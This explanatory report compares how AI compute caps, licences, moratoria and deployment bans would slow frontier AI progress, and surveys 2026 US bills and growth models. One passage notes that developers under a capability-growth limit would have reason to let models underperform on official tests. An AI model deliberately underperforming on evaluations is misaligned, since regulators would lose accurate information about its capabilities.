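# Restricting AI training or restricting AI deployment: effects on the pace of frontier progress

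## Two kinds of restriction and the inputs to frontier progress

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train them by running very large computations on specialised chips, and earn money by letting customers use them. A government that wants to restrict the technology, for example after a disaster to which an AI system contributed, can limit the making or improving of models (a training-targeted restriction) or their release or use (a deployment-targeted restriction).

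Suppose two countries with equally advanced AI companies suffer the same disaster. One requires providers to obtain a licence before releasing a new model and to check every user's identity. The other does not restrict release or use but caps the computing power that may go into training. In which country does the next level of capability arrive later, and by how much?

A cap on computing power may well slow frontier progress more than a restriction on deployment, but the comparison depends on what goes into progress and which of those inputs each rule affects. Restricting deployment can slow research by driving away customers, whose payments fund it. It can also speed research up by leaving a company with idle chips that it can use for research instead. A cap on computing power still leaves researchers free to look for methods that get more out of the same chips.

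### Six measures

To develop a model, researchers first run experiments, most of them small, to find out which methods work. They then carry out a final training run, which produces the model. Staff test the model and use it internally, increasingly for AI research. The company then releases it, and customers use it. The measures below apply to different steps in this process. Amounts of computing power are given in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs.

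| Measure | Example | Step it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | A provider must see a passport or company registration before it opens an account | Use, by people who cannot or will not identify themselves |
| Release licence | A developer needs a permit before it offers a new model to outsiders | Release |
| Sector ban | Banks may not let AI models decide on loans | Use, in one industry |
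| Compute cap | No training run may exceed 10^26 FLOP | The final training run, above that size |
| Training licence | A developer needs a permit before it starts a run above a set size | The start of the final training run |
| Moratorium | For twelve months nobody may train a model stronger than today's best | The final training run, and experiments too if the wording is broad |

The first three target deployment and the last three target training. The two licences have similar names but work very differently. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) compares a licence to deploy with drug approval, where a company may sell only drugs that have passed the required tests. The paper adds that this licence may not be enough, because before a model is released, thieves can steal it and its developers already use it internally. A licence to develop would cover that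 period, and the paper cites as precedents the special certificates for experimental aircraft and the registration of laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. How much a licence to develop delays progress depends on its conditions. One that requires good security and a risk assessment might cause little delay, while one that the regulator never grants is in effect a moratorium.

Caps can invite evasion. Toner and Fist, who ran expert workshops on frontier regulation in 2023, warned that a threshold tied to strict duties would tempt developers to use creative accounting about how much compute a system had used. They pointed to American banking, where a duty to report transactions above $10,000 led people to split large payments into smaller ones.

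A moratorium has to cover models that the public never sees. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that a simple way to enforce one is to require companies to use all their compute to serve customers, leaving none for training. The group concedes that companies might still stockpile training data for later, and that their engineers would keep making existing models cheaper to run.

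### What goes into a better model

Compute, the computing power used to train and run models, is the input that regulators can most easily count. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that produces a more capable model from the same compute. The two multiply, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models capability as a function of A × T, where T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. This product is effective training compute, and Epoch AI, a research institute, bases its growth model on the same idea. If a developer's methods become three times as efficient, it can train the same model on a third of the chips or a better model on the same number of chips.

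Training compute and algorithmic efficiency have both grown fast. In the estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. Estimates of the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency range from a factor of 1.5 at small scale to a factor of three for pretraining, the first phase of training, and from 3.5 to ten for the whole training process.

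In the same model, methods improve through the work of researchers, compute for experiments, and AI systems that do part of the research. AI systems have recently become a serious input. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work by its models had grown a hundredfold in six months. An important unknown is how well these inputs can replace one another. If a researcher with few chips can still find good methods, a cap on compute slows progress less than it would if every idea needed a large experiment to prove it. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure this and describe it as inconclusive.

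Restricting deployment could slow frontier progress by reducing the money developers have for compute. Compute is Anthropic's largest expense, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop but caution that developers' budgets depend mostly on investors' expectations and less on current sales. A deployment restriction could therefore shrink the research budget before any customers leave, if investors take it as a sign of stricter limits to come. If they regard it as temporary, it might not affect the budget for years.

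Developers also learn from users. Anderljung and colleagues note that people discovered that a model solves problems better when told to reason step by step, and that a user stumbled on a bizarre malfunction in GPT-3 years after its release. Companies can also train on customers' conversations. A release ban cuts off both the discoveries and the training data. It is hard to say how much this matters at today's frontier. Staff and hired testers can replace some of what the public finds, but they can hardly match the variety of millions of users.

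### How a developer divides its chips

A developer uses compute mainly for research and external inference. Research compute covers experiments, automated researchers and training runs. External inference means running finished models for paying customers. Running models for the developer's own purposes is also inference, but it counts as research compute when it serves AI research.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and customers in 2025, after research took the larger share the year before. Anthropic devotes a larger share to research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that in the first half of 2026, at most 27% of the company's compute spending went to serving paying customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use. The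 rest went to free public access. Anthropic's figures are shares of spending rather than of chips, so the two companies are only loosely comparable.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of research compute spending that went to the runs that produced released models. It was about 10% for OpenAI in 2024, 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, the latter two both Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. A cap on the size of single runs therefore leaves most research spending unaffected, whereas a cap on a developer's total research compute limits the experiments that produce better methods.

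### Slowdown and delay, internal and public

People who argue about the speed of AI often misunderstand each other because they measure different things. A slowdown factor is how many times longer the step from one capability level to another takes under a restriction. A delay is the difference, in months or years, between the dates at which a capability arrives with and without the restriction. If a step would normally take T months and a restriction with slowdown factor s stays in force throughout, the delay is (s − 1) × T. With a factor of 1.5, a twelve-month step is delayed by six months and a four-month step by two.

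Most restrictions end, however. Over D months under a restriction, developers make D/s months' worth of ordinary progress, so later capabilities arrive D × (1 − 1/s) months late. A rule that halves the pace for two years therefore delays them by twelve months, as does a complete one-year moratorium. Both figures assume that progress then resumes at its old pace. If compute or ideas have accumulated in the meantime, progress may be faster for a while after the restriction ends, which would shorten the delay.

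The growth rates above give a rough estimate of the slowdown factor. Suppose a cap freezes training compute at its present level while methods keep improving at the same rate, and capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as it roughly has so far. The slowdown factor is then about 2.3 to 2.5 if methods improve threefold a year, and 1.6 to 1.7 if they improve tenfold. The weak point in this estimate is the assumption that methods would improve as quickly on frozen compute.

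The measured effect of a restriction also depends on whether one tracks the internal frontier, which is the most capable model inside any developer, or the public frontier, which is the most capable model outsiders can use. For example, a developer's released model might score 100 on some scale and its best internal model 104, with both rising by one point a month. If the government bans new releases for a year, the public model will still score 100 at the end of it, and the internal one will score 116. When the developer then releases its best model, the public frontier will jump by sixteen points. The public would have had a model at 106 after six months without the ban, so it gets that level of capability six months late. Internal progress is not delayed unless the ban also slows research. If lost sales slowed research by a tenth, the internal model would score 114.8 at the end of the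 year, a delay of a little over a month.

Even without a ban, there is a gap between internal use and public release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Twenty of the AI researchers in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gave a clear view on what laboratories would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected laboratories to keep them internal, and a fifth expected public release. One participant thought companies would train a large model, keep it, and sell smaller models trained on its outputs (distillation). The sample is small and the answers are guesses about future conduct, but the most common answer fits the laboratories' incentives.

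Many rules would miss unreleased models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traces the problem to product law, in which duties begin when a product enters the market. Outsiders also know far less about internal systems than about released ones (*AI Behind Closed Doors*, 2025). A release ban could therefore appear to slow progress in public data while internal models kept improving at their usual pace.

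A pause at one company can delay frontier progress less than an equally long pause at every company. If the leading developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six months, the rival catches up after three months and advances the frontier from there, so progress is delayed by only three months. In general, the delay equals the length of the pause or the lead, whichever is shorter, though it could be somewhat longer if the rival had been copying the leader and must now find its own way. Companies understand that pausing alone has a limited effect. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi interprets the company's share prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

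### Four routes from a rule to the frontier

Caps, training licences and moratoria limit research directly by design, because they withhold compute or forbid its use. Restrictions on deployment limit research directly only where they prevent developers from learning from users.

Restricting deployment can also slow progress by reducing revenue and investment, though this takes longer. Fewer sales leave less money for chips and salaries, but most chips for the coming year are already under contract. Anthropic, for example, buys capacity twelve to eighteen months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. A mild rule, such as an identity check, may not reduce revenue at all. Anthropic says demand exceeds its compute, so other customers would probably replace any the check turned away.

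A ban on releases would cut revenue, but it would also free chips for research. If OpenAI moved every chip that served customers in 2025 to research, its research compute would double. At Anthropic, judging by spending, the increase would be at most about one and a half times. This shift could happen within weeks of a sweeping release ban, long before the lost revenue had an effect. Such a ban might therefore speed up internal frontier progress at first and slow it later, once the developer could no longer pay for the chips. A rule that blocked only new products and left existing ones on sale would free fewer chips, and developers would lose less revenue.

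The last route is relocation, in which developers move research to a country without the rule or investors back rivals already there. Restrictions on training are more exposed to this than restrictions on deployment, because a compute cap applies where the data centre is. Moving researchers abroad does not help a developer avoid a sector ban, which applies where the customer is. Relocation also takes time, and foreign rivals may progress more slowly when the leader slows. The AI Futures Project argues that Chinese developers draw much of their progress from American models and methods, and guesses that they would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted.

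### Borderline measures

Whether a measure targets training or deployment is not always obvious. A limit on data-centre construction is training-targeted in effect because it reduces the total compute that research draws on, although a developer can protect its research by serving fewer customers. Chip export controls are training-targeted restrictions on foreign developers but do not restrict domestic ones. A rule requiring developers to devote a minimum share of compute to customers looks like a deployment rule, but it caps research. A 70% minimum leaves at most 30% for everything else, and a 100% minimum is a moratorium on research.

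Identity checks on people who rent very large amounts of compute, which Toner and Fist discuss, are also training-targeted measures because they screen those who make models rather than those who use them. The same is true of a proposal from the AI Futures Project to let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, because it restricts the use of models to improve models. Under this proposal, the public might get a model before the developer's own researchers could use it for AI research, which would reverse the usual order.

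## What the orders and bills of 2026 restrict

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the year's major frontier AI bills. American developers instead faced an executive order that invites them to submit new models for review, state laws that require disclosure, and a growing number of local limits on data centres. The bills still matter because a government that has to act quickly after a disaster may well take up an existing text. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce any that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

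The last column of the table shows whether a company could escape a measure by moving its data centres abroad.

| Measure | Latest status found | Trigger | Step blocked | Internal use covered? | Binds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force since 2 June 2026 | High score on a classified cyber benchmark | None by law; up to 30 days' voluntary review before release | No | Voluntary participation |
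| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate, 3 December 2026 | Planned release of an advanced model | Release without approval | Approval concerns release | Market |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | In House committee, September 2026; since revised | Finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Development, release or internal use of the model concerned | Yes | Market: any developer active in US commerce |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, December 2026 | Any new frontier model, before deployment | Release and internal deployment; possibly the pace of development | Yes | Company: evaluators work inside it |
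| GUARD Act | Introduced in the Senate, October 2025 | Use of a chatbot | Use by people who do not prove their age | No | Market |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Applied since February 2025 | A practice on the banned list | Sale and use for that practice | Only for a banned practice | Market |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In committee in both houses | Training compute of 10^25 operations | Training, modification, fine-tuning and new releases | Training and changes, yes; running finished models, unclear | Territory, with treaties and export controls for the rest |
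| New York data-centre moratorium | One-year executive order, 2026 | New site above 50 megawatts | Construction | Indirectly | Territory |
| SB 53 (California), RAISE Act (New York) | Enacted | Size of model and developer | None | Not restricted | Developers active in the state |

### Review before release

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, deals mainly with cybersecurity. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a client memorandum by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues from the law firm Skadden, describes the procedure. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release.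 After that, the model goes to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. The order expressly states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing new models.

Frontier progress would barely slow even if every developer used the full 30 days. The review begins when a model is ready for release, so it delays the public frontier but not the internal one. The delays don't add up, because if every model reaches the public 30 days late, the interval between releases stays the same. The developer loses a month of sales of its newest model each time, though it can keep selling the previous one.

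Critics argue that the order has nevertheless become a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites events from about the first five weeks after the signing. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which led to a suspension of nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the government had requested this instead of the open launch the company had planned. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

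The order gives officials no power to refuse a release, so the critics' argument is about the incentives to take part. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, writes that a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by taking part, because the benchmark is classified. Participation is also commercially valuable because the government has a say in who gets early access. After what happened to Anthropic, Reddy thinks a developer is unlikely to decline and bet that the government would not escalate.

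The administration's answer is the denial in the order itself, and Trump has kept to that position. In September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that relies largely on voluntary audits, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has encouraged the industry to police itself. Yet the scheme has a deadline, which is odd if it is voluntary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the White House's SI Force, which deals with superintelligence, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

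The critics seem to have the better case for June and July 2026, because a government request was enough to hold back a finished model. It is harder to judge whether this amounts to a standing system. The White House shared a draft of its review framework with the developers in late July, according to press reports collected in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It had still not published the framework on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic unknowns, such as which models the framework covers. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent evidence.

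The length of the wait affects the pace of progress more than whether the process is called licensing. Twelve days passed between the limited launch of GPT-5.6 and the report that the government had cleared a broad launch. If that is typical, de facto licensing delays the public frontier by weeks and the internal frontier hardly at all. One case cannot show how long the government would hold back a model it considered very dangerous.

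Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make approval compulsory. Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime for advanced models, which would in effect write the administration's current practice into law, with independent organisations carrying out the evaluations. A refusal would restrict deployment far more than a slow review, because the public would not get the model at all. The developer could still use the refused model for AI research, unless the conditions of approval also covered internal use.

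### Emergency orders and limits on development

The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would both regulate developers' internal activities. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced in the House on 23 July (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has since revised it, without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three frontier bills because it contains no binding federal safety standards, and note that it leaves stronger state laws in place. The July version would have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier models.

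The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which excludes internal use. Large developers would still have to publish a framework explaining how they decide whether to use a model internally. The regulator could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even as methods improve.

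Most of the bill's duties concern disclosure and audits and would not stop a training run, but an emergency power could. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic, roughly, if the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control. A provisional order lasts 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding.

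A provisional order followed by one final order would therefore last at most 135 days. Even that could have little effect on the frontier, since an order concerns a particular developer's model and rivals could catch up in the meantime. If the order covers only one of its models, the developer can move staff and chips to another. To stop the whole industry, the Secretary would apparently need a finding against each company's models. That might be possible after a disaster if all the leading models shared the dangerous ability, but it would be much harder if the disaster came from one company's mistake.

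Anthropic has proposed a narrower power. Under the draft it has shown lawmakers, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to a Politico report summarised by CNA. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Requiring a court hearing would probably make halts slower and rarer, which would benefit Anthropic, whose models have already been suspended once.

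The AI Kill Switch Act, also before the House, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to shut down AI systems that cause certain catastrophic incidents, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such an order would remove a particular system from use but would not in itself forbid the developer to train a successor.

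The SAFE AI Act could slow development much more directly. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed. Their proposal is unrelated to Senator Mark Warner's proposal of the same name. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would have government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models against federal safety standards before internal or external deployment. The Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

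Testing before internal use can slow research in a way that the 30-day review under the executive order cannot. Suppose a new model would speed up a developer's research by a fifth, but evaluators need two months to test it. The developer then does two months of research without that help, and it faces a similar wait with each new generation of models. These waits would slow research more as AI systems took over more of the work, but they would have little effect if the evaluators could finish most of their testing during training.

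The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or limit the inputs to development. If CAISI allowed capabilities to grow at half their present rate, the slowdown factor would be two. A developer could not escape a limit on capability growth by finding better methods, as it could under a compute cap. But officials can count chips far more easily than they can measure how much more capable one model is than another, and a developer under such a limit would have reason to let its models underperform on the official tests.

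CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight of development, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill with a similar aim, which would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement (designing more capable AI) until federal safeguards exist.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, most of its provisions would apply from July 2028. Developers might use the delay to train models earlier than planned.

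### Rules for particular users and uses

The GUARD Act is the closest American example of an identity check. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025 to protect children from harmful chatbots. Companies would have to verify the age of everyone who uses their chatbots, and they could not offer minors AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate friendship or romance. Developers would lose some young users and some adults who object to showing identification, but the bill would still let them train and release any model.

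Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act already bans certain uses outright, including social scoring and most systems that infer the emotions of employees or pupils. The ban applies to any company that offers such a system in the EU, wherever the company is based. Levi and colleagues note that the Act imposes duties for other sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The banned practices probably bring frontier developers little revenue, so the European rules are poor evidence of how a broad sector ban, such as one on all AI in banking, would affect research budgets.

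In the United States, a state could impose such a ban. Even the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which included an override of state law, would have left states free to regulate those who deploy and use AI.

### The proposed pause on training

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 and 24 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. It would pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the House bill generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that had not yet been released.

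The threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, and models already on the market exceed it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024. The pause would therefore stop developers from training even models well behind today's frontier.

Developers could apparently keep selling models they had already released, since the deployment ban covers unreleased ones. But they could not change those models, which on a literal reading would rule out retraining one to remove a dangerous fault. Revenue would continue at first, and chips that had been training new models could serve customers instead. A release ban would shift chips from serving customers to training.

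Systems below the threshold fall outside the definition, so a developer could still run many small experiments to look for better methods, which would be ready for use when the pause ended. According to The Standard, the bill would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence. That restriction might cover some of this research regardless of model size.

The permanent ban could matter more than the pause. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Crowell & Moring list the ability to accelerate AI research and development among the bill's criteria. If these terms are read broadly, models that developers already use for research could fall under the ban, and frontier progress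 would then stop permanently. The ban would have no effect until some later generation of models if the terms are read narrowly.

The pause has no end date and would last until the new department was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. The SAFE AI draft allows 18 months for most of its provisions, and creating a cabinet department and writing rules for a new technology could easily take longer.

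### Data centres and disclosure

Some limits on compute are already law at local level. In the November 2026 elections, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. That count is a poor guide to their total effect, since a small town's measure counts as much as a statewide one. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had earlier imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres above 50 megawatts, as Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reports.

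These measures affect training only indirectly and after a delay. Existing data centres keep running, and a company that cannot build in one county can look for a site in another. A national moratorium would be much harder to avoid. Sanders proposed one in a March 2026 bill, summarised in congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of large AI data centres until Congress had passed laws on safety review, worker and environmental protection, and community approval. Developers would keep their current compute, but it would stop growing once they had filled existing buildings with better chips, or sooner if the ban on upgrades prevented this.

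State laws on frontier AI do not block training or release. California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the supporting evidence, and public bodies check the claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) notes that New York, with its RAISE Act, and Illinois, with SB 315, have followed with similar frameworks. SB 315 also requires outside audits, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Their support suggests that they expect compliance to take little time. The disclosures could still lead to delays if they gave a government grounds for an emergency order.

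### Enforcement, exemptions and duration

The effect of these bills depends largely on whether officials would use the powers they grant. The FRONTIER Act allows the Secretary of Commerce to issue emergency orders, and the SAFE AI draft allows the Secretary to block releases. The Secretary serves under the president, and AP reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. A reluctant administration might leave these powers unused even after a serious incident. The export controls of June 2026 showed that existing law was enough for a determined administration to take two models off the market.

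Penalties also deter some companies more than others. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, breaking an emergency order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. For a company that earns $100 million a day, one such fine would take up to a tenth of its revenue, and the company might accept that for a few months' lead. But wilful violations would also be crimes, and executives may fear prosecution more than fines. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, they would face up to 20 years in prison.

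Exemptions in the FRONTIER Act could let some work continue despite restrictions. The bill's definition of deployment excludes giving an outside company access to a model if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a developer could call a large group of early customers testers. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risk from lawful federal government activity, which might allow military projects to continue while commercial ones stopped.

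How long a restriction lasts depends partly on politics. A president can revoke an executive order at any time. The length of the pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would depend on how a new department is staffed. Congress could prolong the pause for years by refusing to fund the posts, while a president who wanted to end it could quickly fill them with people willing to write lenient rules.

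## Growth models of less research compute and of a pause that ends

Several bills in Congress would leave developers with less compute for research, or with none for a time. To estimate how many months such a rule would delay progress, forecasters use growth models, which are equations that relate the compute a developer uses for research to how fast its AI models improve. The estimates depend on a few parameters that nobody has measured well, so understanding how the growth models work is as important as knowing their results.

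### A tenfold cut

In simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, a developer that loses 90% of its research compute slows down by a factor of about six (80% interval: 3.5 to 8). The developer cuts experiments, automated researchers and training runs by the same proportion. If the cut comes two years before AI can fully automate coding, the factor is about five.

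The simulations compare two developers whose compute and staff stop growing at the same moment, and one of them also loses 90% of its compute. The slowdown would be larger compared with a developer whose compute kept growing.

Two equations explain most of the result. Let E be effective training compute, T the operations a developer uses for training per year, and A algorithmic efficiency. A year of training adds T × A to E, so the pace of progress, meaning the percentage growth of E, is T × A / E.

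The efficiency of a developer's methods, A, grows at a percentage rate of R / A^b. R is research effort, which combines experiments with the work of human and automated researchers, and b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b = 1, a developer that has doubled the efficiency of its methods needs twice the research effort to keep improving them at the same rate.

When the developer loses nine tenths of its research compute, it trains ten times more slowly from that day, and the pace drops to a tenth. Research effort drops by a smaller factor, r, because people and ideas count as well as chips. Methods then improve faster than models do, and each remaining training operation achieves more. The pace recovers until models and methods improve at the same rate. To find the lasting slowdown factor N, compare the two developers at the same level of capability:

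1. The pace of training is T × A / E. T is ten times lower but the pace is only N times lower, so A must be 10/N times higher.
2. The pace of research is R / A^b. R is r times lower, and the better methods make further ideas (10/N)^b times harder to find. Therefore N = r × (10/N)^b.
3. Solving for N gives N = (r × 10^b)^(1/(1 + b)).

If research effort falls to a quarter (r = 4) and b = 1, N is the square root of 40, or about 6.3. The developer with fewer chips is about 6.3 times slower rather than ten times slower, because it reaches each level of capability with methods about 1.6 times as efficient.

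If ideas get harder to find very quickly (a large b), the developer can hardly make up for lost chips with better methods, and N approaches ten. If ideas barely get harder to find (b near zero), better methods eventually make up for the lost training compute, leaving only the loss of research effort, and N approaches r. The table shows values in between.

| Slowdown factor N after a tenfold cut | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
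|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort falls 2.5-fold | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| Research effort falls fourfold | 5.4 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| Research effort falls sixfold | 7.1 | 7.7 | 8.4 |

Even large uncertainty about b changes N only moderately. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, estimates a closely related parameter, the returns to software research, at 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Above one, progress accelerates once AI does the research, and below one it slows down. The range includes both outcomes, yet if r = 4, translating it roughly into values of b gives slowdown factors between 4.6 and 6.9.

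Which chips a rule takes away matters more. With the same illustrative values, a tenfold cut to training compute alone gives a lasting factor of 3.2, and a tenfold cut to experiments and automated researchers alone gives a factor of two. Both cuts together give the product, 6.3. Training compute has the larger effect even though final training runs took only about a tenth to a quarter of research spending at the developers that Denain and Wu studied. A cap on large runs could therefore slow progress more than their share of the budget suggests. The effect would be smaller than the factor of 3.2 implies if developers could spread training over several smaller runs, or if they moved the freed chips to experiments.

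The formula also works for smaller cuts. If a tenfold cut in research compute reduces effort fourfold, and smaller cuts follow the same curve, halving research compute slows progress by a factor of about 1.7. Applied to increases in compute, the formula gives a rough upper estimate of how much a release ban could speed up research by freeing chips. OpenAI could have at most doubled its research compute in 2025, which would eventually make progress about 1.7 times faster. Anthropic could have reached at most 1.5 times its research compute, which would make progress about 1.4 times faster. Extra chips probably help less than the formula implies if the number of researchers stays the same.

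A cut in research compute slows progress more once AI systems do much of the research, because the automated researchers run on the same chips as the experiments. If research effort is proportional to the square root of experiment compute times the fourth root of the number of automated researchers, cutting experiment compute by nine tenths reduces effort 3.2-fold. Cutting the number of automated researchers by nine tenths as well reduces it 5.6-fold in total. With b = 1, N rises from 5.6 to 7.5.

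### Why older models give other answers

Earlier forecasts of AI progress, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, also combined compute with methods. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), they measure capability by effective compute, which is all past training compute multiplied by current algorithmic efficiency. Both models estimate how much effective compute AI needs to automate research tasks, and count the automated work as a contribution to further software progress.

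That works well enough while compute grows smoothly, but it handles a sudden cut badly. If a forecaster applies the cut to the accumulated total, capability falls tenfold overnight, as though the developer had deleted its best model. In reality the developer keeps that model and can train it further and use it for research, so this version overestimates the slowdown. If the forecaster instead keeps the total and lets it grow more slowly, each new method multiplies all the compute the developer has ever spent, including runs that finished years earlier. Progress then continues at nearly the speed of software improvement, and the cut appears to slow it by about half or less. This underestimates the slowdown, because a developer has to spend compute to benefit from a better method.

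The two-equation model avoids both errors by counting each year's training at the efficiency of that year's methods. But it treats all training as one continuous run. Developers sometimes have to start from scratch, such as when they change an AI model's architecture, and that takes far longer with a tenth of the chips. So a real cut would probably slow progress somewhat more than it does in the simulations.

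### When compute stops growing, or grows more slowly

Many caps would let developers keep using the chips they have but not add more. The rough slowdown factor of 1.6 to 2.5 for such a freeze holds only if methods keep improving at their present rate. Under the law above, with b = 1 and constant research effort, methods that had been improving threefold a year would improve at half that rate after about eleven months, and the rate would keep falling.

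In simulations with the AI Futures Model, the delay from a compute freeze depends heavily on when it starts. With one forecaster's median settings, AI fully automates coding in 2030 if there is no freeze. If experiment and training compute stop growing at the start of 2027, this happens in 2039, which makes progress about four times slower. If they stop growing at the start of 2029, it happens in March 2031, about a year later than without a freeze. Getting from there to superintelligence then takes four years instead of 1.33.

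A freeze lets developers keep the chips they have but stops them from adding more, so it hardly delays a capability that is already close. In the model, about 70% of the yearly growth in research effort comes from additional experiment compute and most of the rest from hiring. A government that imposed a freeze after a disaster would therefore see little effect for some months, and might wrongly conclude that it had failed.

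*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) ties progress to compute even more closely. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from the testing organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with 50% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. From 2019 to 2025 the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's research compute grew exponentially over nearly the same period.

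In their model, time horizon depends on effective training compute, and methods improve only through experiments. Because ideas get harder to find, methods can keep improving at a steady rate only if the experiments keep growing. Over time, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experiment compute. The growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, the two parts of effective compute, are then both proportional to the growth rate of compute, and so is the growth rate of the time horizon. If research compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast, a slowdown factor of two.

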